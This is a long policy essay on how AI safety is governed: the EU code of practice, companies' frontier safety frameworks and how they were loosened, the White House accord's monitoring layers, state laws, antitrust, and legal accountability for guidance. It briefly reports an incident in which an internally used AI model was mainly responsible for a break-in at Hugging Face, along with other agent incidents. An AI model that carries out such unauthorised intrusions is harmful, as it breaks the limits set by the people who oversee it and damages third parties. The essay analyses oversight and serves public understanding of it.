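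One of the code's checks requires a provider to send the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and many more if the office asks. The office could use them to spot a badly designed test, but they would not reveal a test the provider never ran, and the provider still decides whether a risk is acceptable. The incidents support the letter's argument, because outside researchers found the wiki takeover, and most of what the public knows about the Hugging Face break-in came from the two companies involved.

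The Commission does not seem to have answered the letter directly, but it has defended its ability to supervise. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, Virkkunen wrote in reply to an earlier parliamentary question that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the letter, has recommended that at least 160 people work on supervising general-purpose models alone by 2030.

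The office can also learn things that companies have not declared. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a confidential tool for whistleblowers and a channel for firms that build products on other companies' models. These may be more useful than extra paperwork, because employees and customers can report problems that a provider leaves out. The office could learn still more by evaluating a model itself, but the Commission said in December that it had sent OpenAI and Anthropic only requests for information.

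### Why the high-risk rules are late

The duties on general-purpose models took effect on schedule, but the rules for high-risk systems, which include software that sorts job applications or decides who can get a loan, were delayed. The main rules were due to apply in August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, in August 2027. The 2026 amendments to the Act moved these dates to December 2027 and August 2028, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported.

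Missing standards were a major cause of the delay. According to Christoph, the Commission first proposed to make the delay depend on when harmonised standards and the arrangements for checking products were ready. Businesses had complained about the lack of standards, and the Future of Life Institute's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* lists this lack among the difficulties facing companies that adapt AI models and systems. The amended Act has fixed dates, so the rules should now start even if the standards are late again, unless the legislature grants another delay.

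Guidance was also late. Some organisations will have to assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before they use it. The official template they must follow is still a draft, which the Commission published in November 2026 and is taking comments on until 15 January 2027. Under the original start date, these organisations would have had to begin their assessments before the draft was published.

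The EU could have kept the original date despite the missing documents, because companies can comply without harmonised standards. The legislature could have delayed only the penalties, as it did for general-purpose models. Instead, it postponed the duties themselves in a law that also eased other requirements, so a wish to reduce the burden on companies probably contributed to the delay.

General-purpose models had no harmonised standards either. The EU used a code instead, which took less than ten months from the first plenary meeting to the final text and helped the EU keep to its original date. This is a point in favour of codes, but the drafters had an easier job because they wrote the safety chapter for a small number of developers and let each one set its own risk limits. The standards for high-risk systems have to work for employers, banks, hospitals and many other users of AI, and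 must be more precise because they carry the presumption of compliance that the code lacks.

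## What do AI safety commitments achieve with no statute behind them?

In Seoul in May 2024, AI developers promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. Unlike the EU's code, this promise had no statute behind it. The companies agreed to set limits on the severe risks they would accept, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks within those limits.

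*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study by the non-profit SaferAI, reports that twelve companies published a framework. Six others signed the commitments at the Seoul summit but had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI, which now calls itself Z.ai. The promise probably still made a difference, because few developers had a framework before the summit, and Meta and xAI published theirs in the month of the deadline.

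Anyone could check a company's website to see whether it had published the document as promised, but it is much harder to tell whether the company is keeping the promises in the document.

### What the frameworks promise

The SaferAI researchers scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored zero on a criterion if it never mentioned the subject, and 50 percent if it described a structured approach with important gaps. The researchers gave more weight to the criteria they thought most important. Each of the four groups in the table counts for a quarter of the total.

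| Group | What it covers | Median score | Highest score | Score if a company copied the best practice on every criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Listing known risks, looking for unknown ones, working out how they could cause harm | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | Deciding how much risk is acceptable and how to measure it | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
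| Risk treatment | Security, safeguards against misuse, monitoring | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Risk governance | Who decides, who checks them, what the company discloses | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |

Overall, Anthropic scored 34 percent and OpenAI 33 percent. The Emirati company G42 scored 24 percent, Meta 21 and Google DeepMind 20. Microsoft and Amazon scored 18, xAI and Nvidia 16, Magic 11, Naver 10 and Cohere 8.

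These scores are very low partly because the standard is demanding. The researchers call it aspirational, and it comes from industries that have had decades to develop their methods. Comparing companies with each other is fairer. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median, so most companies could improve a lot without developing new methods. This is especially true of governance, since banks have long had risk officers and internal auditors.

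The study's ranking is less reliable than its overall findings. SaferAI helped G42 write the framework that came third. The study also scores only what a framework contains, so a careful company with a short document can rank below a careless one with a long document. Meta narrowly beat Google DeepMind in the study, but AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also counts other safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent.

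The study's most important finding is that the frameworks are vaguely worded. Most use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining the risk it would accept, because they used terms such as "severe" without giving a test that an outsider could apply.

Suppose one company promises to delay any model that breaks into more than 10 of 50 test networks, and another says it may consider delaying a model that poses severe cyber risk. If each then releases, without delay, a model that breaks into 30 of the networks, the first has clearly broken its promise, but the second may have considered a delay and decided against it.

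Outsiders can catch a company that breaks a specific promise. xAI had committed to share the results of its safety evaluations, but anyone could see that it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report such results.

Few frameworks provide for outside checks that could make up for vague wording. G42 promised annual external audits of whether it was following its framework. Anthropic promised an outside review about once a year, but only of whether it had followed its procedures. Such a review would not show whether the procedures kept people safe. None of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators report their findings independently and without suppression, so an evaluator who finds a serious problem may need the company's permission to tell anyone.

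### How companies loosen their own promises

A company can also rewrite a framework after publishing it. xAI's draft of February 2025 included specific limits on dangerous abilities and a commitment to have outside experts test its safeguards. The final version, published in August, omitted both. It also replaced "would" with "may" in several places. For example, the draft said xAI would immediately notify law enforcement of certain threats, while the final version said it "may" do so. Grok 4, released in July, exceeded the draft's limits on cyberattack abilities.

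In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the risks its framework covers but loosened other parts. The earlier version treated a model as potentially dangerous if it could, for example, double the pace of AI research compared with 2020 to 2024. The new version refers only to "substantially accelerating" research from historical rates. It also lets the company consider how much risk a model adds beyond what competitors' models already pose.

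Judging a model's risk against that of competitors' models can weaken standards across a whole industry. If every company allowed itself to release a model up to 5 percent riskier than the riskiest one on the market, four successive releases at that limit would raise the highest risk by about 22 percent without any company breaking its own rule. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has pointed out, however, that a company with fixed limits could lose out to less careful competitors.

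Stelling and colleagues accept that some of these changes may reflect learning, and that a company can simplify its public document while improving its internal practice. But neither xAI nor Google DeepMind clearly explained the changes, so outsiders could not tell whether they were improvements or a retreat from earlier commitments.

### The pledge that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic explained its decision when it withdrew its best-known commitment. In 2023 it had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, which in practice meant pausing on its own if its safety work fell behind. The third version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dropped the unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026.

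The company argued that pausing while other developers continued could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their influence. It replaced the old commitments with a promise to publish a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models. It also separated what it would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do.

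The change was less sudden than it appeared. The previous version already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor without equivalent ones got ahead, on the grounds that Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. To use this exception, Anthropic would have had to explain why a particular competitor justified the decision.

Critics see the withdrawal as evidence that such promises fail when they become a burden to keep. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the organisers cited the February decision and that the statement accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it. More than 1,000 people signed within a week.

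Anthropic's argument has some force, since a pause by one company does little if its rivals continue. But this was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. By the time it changed the policy, the models were far more capable and a pause would have been far more expensive. The new policy is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitment not to develop a model whose risks a company cannot keep within its limits, which included no exception for competitors' actions.

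The episode supports the earlier prediction that developers keep voluntary measures while they are easy to keep and drop them when they become burdensome. But it is only one case, and Anthropic may have been unusual mainly because it had made a promise definite enough to withdraw. Several other companies had never clearly given up their freedom to continue.

### The White House accord

The US government's main response to the summer's incidents with AI agents was another set of voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. Microsoft and Amazon, which had published frameworks after the Seoul summit, did not sign.

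*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. A company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives all their reports. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards.

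The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The table lists these dates beside the SaferAI scores, which roughly indicate what the signatories had already promised.

| What the accord asks for | Date agreed in December | Highest SaferAI scores among the signatories, on the closest measure |
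|---|---|---|
| Controls on models' abilities and behavior | Plan by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | Anthropic 41%, OpenAI 38% |
| Internal team to check the controls | 31 December 2026 | Anthropic 25%, Google DeepMind and xAI 10% |
| Independent outside auditor | Hired by 31 December 2026 | Anthropic 75%, OpenAI 50% |
| Independent board committee | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 | OpenAI 90%, Anthropic 25% |

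The accord's commitment to a board committee that oversees AI risk is new for several signatories. Google DeepMind, Meta, Nvidia and xAI all scored 10 percent or less on having one. If all four have a working committee by February, it will be reasonable to credit the accord, unless the companies were already planning the change.

The dates are easy to check but do not cover the most important work. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that no deadline requires an auditor to finish anything. The companies will also hire their auditors a month before they must have minimum standards in place, so at first an auditor may have little to audit against. The standards are "internal", which suggests that each company will write its own. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the FCC, makes this his main complaint in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI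 pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026), arguing that the companies remain free to define the scope of their own oversight.

Supporters and critics disagree about whether the accord is a first step or a substitute for law. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Meta's Mark Zuckerberg also called it a start. Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) under President Biden, told ABC News that self-regulation by big technology companies had been "a proven failure" (*Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026).

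### What happens if a signatory fails?

Trump's voluntary AI safety accord states no consequences for a company that ignores it, The News International reported in *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding". Before the text came out, House Speaker Mike Johnson had mentioned "consequences" for companies that fell short, according to Gold and Talcott's *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* (2026).

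The threat of legislation could still give the companies a reason to comply. The accord says that it may eventually make sense to turn the four steps into "laws and regulations", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. This resembles the agency threats that Wu defends, but companies have little reason to fear it. Trump opposes new federal legislation on AI and Congress is deadlocked, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

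The FTC might offer another route, because it can act against companies that deceive consumers and has done so against companies that broke their published privacy promises. Duball noticed that Trump left the FTC out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI. However, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force* that a few days later Trump chose the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, to help lead the task force. It would be easy for the FTC to pursue a company that falsely claimed to have hired an independent auditor, but much harder to pursue one that hired a lenient auditor, because the accord does not define a good audit.

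Private lawsuits may worry the companies more. OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, based on a California law against unauthorised computer access. Anthropic warned potential investors about "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over its chatbots. These claims depend on existing law rather than the accord, but a plaintiff could cite a broken commitment as evidence that a company knew what precautions it should take. That could encourage companies to keep their commitments or make fewer of them.

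For now, the signatories' strongest reason to comply is probably their relationship with the government, one of the four incentives Parrillo identified. The government can buy from them or stop buying, and a few named companies with a public deadline cannot easily hide a failure to meet it. This gives them good reason to hire an auditor by 31 December, but much less reason to hire a strict one.

### How a promise becomes law

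California has gone further by legally requiring companies to follow their own frameworks. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

Such a developer must publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased models from theft. It must also cover the risks of models the company uses only internally. The EU's Act may not apply to some of those models, including the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in.

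The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's violation of its own framework. This is the main change from Seoul, where a company that ignored its framework risked only criticism. But $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company the main duties cover, and almost nothing for Google. Stelling and colleagues add that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. If a framework states only that the company "may" delay a release, a court would struggle to find a violation.

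The fines could even make frameworks vaguer, because a company that makes precise promises is more likely to break one. xAI changed "would" to "may" before the governor signed the law, so that change is not good evidence of this effect. A better test would be to score the same companies' frameworks again and see whether they became less specific after January 2026, especially in the parts easiest to violate.

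Under SB 53, a company can still change almost anything in its framework by itself, including raising a limit, dropping a kind of risk or promising fewer outside tests. If the change is material, the company must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This rule would have forced xAI and Google DeepMind to explain their 2025 revisions. The justification does not have to be convincing, but the law prevents a company from making material changes quietly.

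A company can also keep its most ambitious promises out of the document that the law covers. In December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Stelling and colleagues chose to score the voluntary policy because it was more comprehensive. Two months after publishing the framework, Anthropic removed the pause commitments from the voluntary policy. The separation shows that a law about published frameworks may not cover everything a company publishes about safety. It does not show that Anthropic was planning the change, and a company might reasonably want to promise more than the law demands without risking a fine.

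New York followed with the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 after agreeing to bring it closer to California's law. From 1 January 2027, it will also require large developers to publish and follow frameworks. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state is also creating an office to oversee developers, which may matter more than the larger fines because its staff will be responsible for reading the frameworks.

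Both laws turn a voluntary practice into a duty but don't specify how safe a model must be. This made them easier to write, since most of the companies they cover already had frameworks. But each company still chooses its own limits, which was the main weakness of the voluntary practice.

### The risk of promising together

If a pause by one company is pointless, the leading companies could instead slow down together. US competition law makes this risky, because it forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell, and a joint delay in releasing better models could look like such an agreement.

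On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. The subscribers will probably find it hardest to show that an agreement existed. Competitors may reach the same view independently, and executives' public support for the same policy does not prove that any of them promised the others to delay a model. A private understanding about release dates would be harder to defend.

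The companies disagree about how much antitrust law prevents them from working together on safety. Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver so that developers could discuss safety, whereas OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said safety work need not wait for one. Lawyers mostly seem closer to Altman. Evan Miller, of the law firm Vinson & Elkins, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller) that the companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Most of the competition experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from regulators would help.

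The legal risk depends largely on what the companies want to agree on. Sharing a method for testing whether a model can escape its test environment need not limit what any of them sells. A common standard for auditors might raise costs and keep out smaller competitors, but the companies could defend it as an improvement in safety. An agreement not to train larger models for six months would carry the most legal risk, but it would also do the most to solve the problem Anthropic described.

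The White House accord mostly falls in the categories with less antitrust risk, since it concerns audits and controls and does not mention slowing down. But its signatories have promised to keep meeting to set standards, and the government's presence does not automatically protect them from antitrust liability. In a 1940 case about oil companies, the Supreme Court held that informal approval from officials did not make a price-fixing scheme lawful. A statute requiring every developer to meet the same safety standard would largely avoid this risk, because the companies would not have to agree on anything.

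## Who answers for requirements made this way?

Legislators answer to voters for a statute, and a US agency may have to defend a binding rule in court. It is harder to say who answers for guidance or a code of practice. Critics complain that officials use these documents to skip rulemaking procedures and exceed their legal powers. They also complain that some groups have too much influence over the text and that officials pressure firms in private. The people the requirements are meant to protect have few ways to object if they are too weak.

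### How US courts tell guidance from a rule

A firm that thinks an agency has disguised a rule as guidance can ask a court to set the document aside because the agency skipped notice and comment. The Congressional Research Service describes two broad ways judges decide such cases.

The more formal approach classifies a document by its legal effect. The document is a binding rule if the agency could punish a firm for violating the document itself, and guidance if the agency would have to prove that the firm broke a statute or an existing regulation.

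Under the more practical approach, judges ask whether the document's wording leaves officials any choice, and sometimes how the agency has used it. The Federal Communications Commission, for example, published a schedule of fines and called it a policy statement. It had applied the schedule about 300 times and claimed to have departed from it in eight cases. The federal appeals court in Washington concluded that the FCC had bound itself, and set the schedule aside.

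Judges can disagree about whether the same document is binding. In 2014 the Obama administration told immigration officials to consider, case by case, protecting certain people from deportation. A district judge called this a binding rule because officials would have almost no real discretion. A dissenting appeals judge objected that the programme had not begun, so nobody knew how officials would use their discretion. The Supreme Court split evenly in 2016, which left the programme blocked and did not settle how courts should decide whether such a document is binding.

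Some courts also treat a document as binding if following it protects firms from enforcement, which is known as a safe harbour. A US agency that published something like the EU's code for general-purpose AI might therefore need notice and comment, even if firms were free to refuse the code. This argument might fail, because following the EU code does not guarantee that a provider has complied with the AI Act.

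*How Binding Is Administrative Guidance?* (Haim, December 2025) examines whether courts consistently distinguish binding from non-binding guidance. The study covers nearly 70,000 documents that three major federal agencies issued between 1970 and 2022. Haim used software to search them for wording that courts had treated as a sign that a document was binding or non-binding. Guidance became more common and more assertive over the decades, until its language was nearly as binding as that of rules. Haim also compared documents that courts had set aside as too binding with documents they had upheld, and found no substantial difference.

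The comparison with rules is less certain than the trend. An earlier paper, *Binding Language in Administrative Guidance Documents* (Haim 2023), found that guidance was less binding than rules, although its language had also become more binding over time. The result about courts could also be explained by judges considering an agency's conduct as well as its wording. A search for binding words would not detect the FCC's 300 fines. Few documents reach a court, so the comparison probably depends on a small number of cases.

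Haim suggests that courts ask only whether the agency followed the procedure for making a rule, rather than read the document's wording so closely. If the agency skipped the procedure, the document would have no binding force, however firmly it was worded. Agencies and firms would find the outcome of this test much easier to predict. But the test would do little for a company that follows guidance to stay on good terms with its regulator, which Parrillo found to be one of the main reasons companies comply.

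Agencies have some good replies to the complaint about procedure. Raso (2010) looked for signs that agencies use guidance strategically, such as changes in its use with a president's time in office or the preferences of Congress, and found that agencies do not often use it to avoid rulemaking. *Agency Control and Internally Binding Norms* points out that guidance must bind an agency's own staff to some extent, because senior officials use it to supervise them. If every inspector could ignore it, similar firms would be treated differently. The Supreme Court has also held that judges may not demand more procedure than the Administrative Procedure Act requires, which may rule out some versions of the practical approach.

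The complaint is weak when applied to NIST's AI guidelines, because NIST cannot fine anyone. It would be much stronger if Congress gave an agency power over AI developers and the agency then set its main requirements through guidance.

### Why a draft is harder to challenge

US courts normally review only "final" agency action. In *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), the Supreme Court set two conditions for finality. The agency must have completed its decision-making, and the result must determine someone's rights or duties or have legal consequences. Final guidance usually meets the first condition but often fails the second. A draft is likely to fail both, because the agency has said it is still deciding.

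An agency can therefore make a document harder to challenge by never finishing it. The FDA's 1987 draft on medical software influenced lawyers' advice for more than seventeen years, and throughout that time the agency could have told a judge that the draft was only tentative. If an agency's reviewers apply a draft to every application, a company could argue that the agency has made up its mind. But the company would need to show what the reviewers do, and much of the evidence is in confidential files.

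Courts have become more willing to review final guidance. *The New Frontier of Guidance Reviewability*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, traces the change to two Supreme Court decisions, in 2012 and 2016, that encouraged judges to consider practical effects. In 2023 an appeals court went further in a case about PredictIt, a website where people trade on the results of elections. In 2014, the staff of the federal futures regulator had said they would not recommend action against the site if it met certain conditions. They withdrew this assurance in 2022, and the court agreed to review the withdrawal.

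The article argues that the court went too far, because a regulator should be free to decide whom to prosecute. But if other courts follow the decision, it could help the medical software companies that now rely on the FDA's promise not to enforce some of its requirements. *The Substantial Impact Approach* (Parsons, 2020) describes conflicting approaches in two federal appeals courts, so much would depend on where the companies sued.

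A firm that cannot challenge guidance immediately can wait and sue when the agency acts on it. In a case about EPA guidance on mining permits, judges refused to review the guidance but said that a company could later challenge the denial of a permit. Waiting can be expensive, and the later challenge may fail. Pacific Legal Foundation's *How agencies make law without making law* describes a business owner who had to stop an expansion because the Army Corps of Engineers applied its Alaska wetlands guide. The owner argued that a national manual required by Congress would not have counted the permafrost on the site as wetland, but lost at every level, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2019. The foundation campaigns against this use of guidance and took the case to the Supreme Court, so its account is one-sided, but the outcome shows that a right to sue later can give a firm little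 protection.

### Did the EU code go beyond the Act?

In the EU, critics have argued more about the limits of the Commission's authority. In April 2025, the legal scholar Martin Ebers made the most detailed case against the third draft of the code, in Verfassungsblog's *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (2025). The argument has five steps:

1. The Act let the Commission approve the code through an implementing act, a legal measure for applying a statute uniformly. Ebers thought that a provider following an approved code would then benefit from a presumption that it had complied.
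2. The EU's Court of Justice treats harmonised standards as part of EU law, and would almost certainly treat an approved code the same way.
3. Both the code's content and the procedure for writing it would therefore have to respect the rule of law.
4. An EU regulation sets out how to write standards, but the drafters of the code had only Article 56 of the Act, which says little about procedure. The European Parliament had no input and the member states had no oversight.
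5. An implementing act cannot add anything to a statute. The third draft did add duties, so the Commission could not lawfully approve it without changes.

The Commission never took the step this argument was meant to prevent. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* records that the Commission and the AI Board, where the member states are represented, found the finished code adequate on 1 August 2025. The Commission issued its assessment as an opinion instead of an implementing act, and the 2026 amendments then removed the option of giving a code general validity. The Board's involvement partly answers the complaint about member states, although it came only at the end.

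The objection to the code's content is still relevant. Ebers's main example was the requirement for outside assessors to examine a model before release, which the final text keeps with some exemptions. The Act's introduction mentions independent external testing only as an option alongside internal testing. Ebers also objected to copyright measures that the Act does not contain, such as steps to stop products built on a model from repeatedly producing infringing material. The final code still expects providers to guard against infringing output. Its rules on collecting data are narrower, and Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, complain that these rules mostly cover data gathered by web crawling.

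Nobody has to sign the code, but that is only a partly convincing reply, because the AI Office's first formal requests to providers included questions about outside evaluators. Still, if the Office fined a provider for refusing outside assessment, the provider could ask the Court of Justice to decide whether the Act required the assessment.

Other critics think the technical drafting concealed political decisions. *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, an article from early 2025, argues that undefined terms in the Act gave the AI Office a lot of discretion. One such term, "general validity", could have meant that the code applied in every member state, or that every provider had to follow it, including those that refused to sign. The article compares the second reading to German labour law, under which the state can extend an agreement between unions and employers to a whole industry. The Commission postponed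 choosing between the two readings, and the legislature eventually settled the matter by deleting the option of general validity.

Some political choices remain in the code. The drafters let each provider set its own risk limits and left discrimination off the list of risks that every provider must assess. Both choices affect how much danger the public has to accept, and no elected body voted on either. In the drafters' defence, Parliament and the Council chose to leave the details to a code, and they can still overrule it by amending the Act. Anyone who writes detailed measures must make such choices. The drafters could have made theirs easier to judge by explaining the final text, as they did for many of the changes in earlier drafts.

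The same article suggests separating measures that explain the Act from voluntary ones that go further, and having the Commission promise not to enforce the voluntary ones. This would answer much of Ebers's objection. But companies would also learn which safety measures they could drop without risking enforcement, possibly including outside assessment.

### Who had access to the drafters?

In April 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, published an investigation based on interviews and lobbying papers. According to Euronews (2025), it concluded that technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" in the drafting and had weakened the rules. The groups said companies had more access to the drafters than other participants did. The US government was also pressing the Commission, and its mission to the EU sent a letter objecting to the code.

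Torchio and Goodger of the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, add that working group members noticed a marked loss of transparency in the last few months, starting around the third draft. Outsiders therefore knew least about the process when the drafters were settling the final wording. Torchio and Goodger still thought the Commission had mostly managed the process skilfully, and their praise is more persuasive because they had help from two organisations that favour strict rules.

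The campaign groups also alleged that consultancies helping the Commission draft the code had conflicts of interest. Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (2025) reported that the groups decided to complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reported that they said the Commission had failed to respond to their concerns. The Commission can point to its independent chairs and the large number of participants as evidence of a fair process, but neither addresses the consultancies' alleged conflicts of interest.

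Industry, by contrast, complained that the drafters asked for things the Act did not require and that companies could not easily do. Ebers likewise objected that academics led the work, many of them without legal training or experience of technical standards, and that experts in writing standards had no meaningful part in it. Few model providers attended the first plenary meeting, which gives this view some support.

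The providers had separate workshops, but that access does not prove influence, and they lost some of their arguments over the drafts. They probably gained more from being able to refuse to sign the code than from the workshops. Extra workshops would not give civil society groups the same influence, because the code can succeed without their signatures. Publishing the minutes of every meeting would at least let outsiders compare what each group asked for with what changed afterwards.

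Harmonised standards may not be a more open alternative. Ebers preferred them partly because a regulation governs how standards bodies work. But in September 2025 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, began examining how the Commission oversees the writing of AI standards and asked it for documents (Anjinho, 2025), and on 27 November 2026 asked it to make this work more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). A standard also has more legal force than the code, so undue influence over its text would matter more.

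### Requests that officials make in private

Officials can also influence a firm without publishing anything. *Ruling by bullying* (Álvarez Ugarte, 2026) studies what happens when officials with regulatory power let a company know they want it to behave differently. The officials don't have to mention a penalty, because the company already knows they could propose a new rule. Álvarez Ugarte counts these communications as threats of regulation and, unlike Wu, would also count policy guidelines that are part of a threatening pattern.

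The paper sorts threats by whether they are public or private and formal or informal. Its main evidence comes from a lawsuit over the Biden administration's efforts to make social media companies remove false claims about COVID-19. The court's decision describes 92 events from 2021. Álvarez Ugarte compared them with a database of 966 public events from the same year to see how much an outsider could have noticed at the time. Of the 92 events, 51 were emails, 14 were meetings and two were calls, so nearly three-quarters were private.

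Public and private pressure often went together. In July 2021 a White House official sent Facebook an angry email demanding answers. Two days later President Biden said that platforms were "killing people", and a Facebook executive then wrote to the surgeon general looking for ways to "de-escalate".

The case is good evidence that most communication in this dispute was private, but weaker evidence that officials forced the companies to do anything. Critics say the district court misrepresented some of the exchanges, and a majority of the Supreme Court found the record inadequate. The case is also unusual because it produced so many internal documents.

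Private pressure allows officials to ask for things they have no legal power to demand. US courts let officials persuade but not coerce, and have trouble telling the two apart. Courts rarely hear such cases, because a company may prefer to comply quietly and its users do not know what officials asked for. Brito similarly objected that nobody would enforce Wu's list of improper threats. Álvarez Ugarte proposes a modest remedy, requiring officials to keep records of their contacts with companies and disclose them regularly.

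A published draft avoids much of this problem. Every firm sees the same text, critics can point out that the regulator lacks the power to impose it, and journalists can compare it with the final version. But regulators may also apply pressure in private. Bank examiners enforced the leveraged lending guidance through confidential letters. The AI Office was in close contact with some providers before it sent its first formal requests, and the public knows little about what they discussed. Officials often need such conversations, since a company will not describe a security weakness in public. They could still publish the subject and date of each meeting, and disclose the details once the weakness no longer matters.

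### What can the public do about weak requirements?

A company that objects to a requirement can refuse to follow it and defend itself if the regulator acts. People who think a requirement is too weak have no such opportunity, because they are complaining that the regulator has failed to act. In 1985 the Supreme Court held that courts should generally not review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. The case began when death row prisoners asked the FDA to act against the use of certain drugs in executions. A patient who objected to the FDA's lenient policy on medical software would face the same difficulty.

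The rule about final decisions creates another obstacle. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, challenged letters in which the US road safety agency told carmakers when they could limit a recall to certain regions. The appeals court in Washington refused to review the letters because it found they were only statements of policy. A driver outside those regions might have had a strong interest in the policy, but the policy did not order the driver to do anything.

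Consumer groups have sometimes won. In 1987 they persuaded the same court that the FDA's limits on a mould toxin in corn were really a binding rule, so the agency should have taken comments first. Such a ruling can force an agency to take comments, but not to choose a stricter limit. It also depends on the agency having set a definite limit to challenge. If guidance lets each AI developer decide how much risk is acceptable, a court may have no binding requirement to set aside.

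The public's position is no stronger in the EU. The Commission approved the AI code through an opinion, and the EU's founding treaties exclude opinions from the acts that the Court of Justice can annul. By choosing an opinion instead of an implementing act, the Commission avoided the overreach that Ebers feared but made its approval harder to challenge.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, instead complained to the Ombudsman in October 2025 that an exemption in the code broke the law, according to *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act’s energy disclosure application* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The Act requires providers to keep up-to-date information on the energy their models use, but the code seems to excuse them in some circumstances.

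The Commission told Lagodinsky that it could only decide whether the code as a whole was adequate, and could not amend it. In *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*, the European Ombudsman announced an inquiry and asked the Commission to explain this position. If the Commission is right, no public body can correct a single faulty measure without reopening the code or changing the Act. The AI Office can still enforce the Act where the code falls short of it, but that would penalise companies for following a text the Commission had approved.

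The inquiry ended in October 2026, almost a year after the complaint. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026) announced the result, which was only an encouragement. The Ombudsman can make the Commission explain itself but cannot order it to change anything. Lagodinsky also had advantages such as a legal staff and a seat in Parliament, which most people lack.

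### What have the remedies cost in speed?

Most proposals for making soft law more accountable borrow something from ordinary lawmaking. The table compares the main ones.

| Remedy | Where officials have tried it | Main benefit | Likely cost in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open comment | FDA guidance; NIST's AI guidelines; the EU code | Officials hear objections before they settle the text | Weeks or months, plus time to read the comments |
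| Published reasons | The second and third drafts of the EU code | Outsiders can see which arguments succeeded | Small for main themes, larger for detailed replies |
| Central register | US agencies under a 2019 presidential order | People can find every document that applies to them | Very small for new guidance |
| Legislative review | The US Congressional Review Act | Elected politicians can reject a document | Small if nobody objects |
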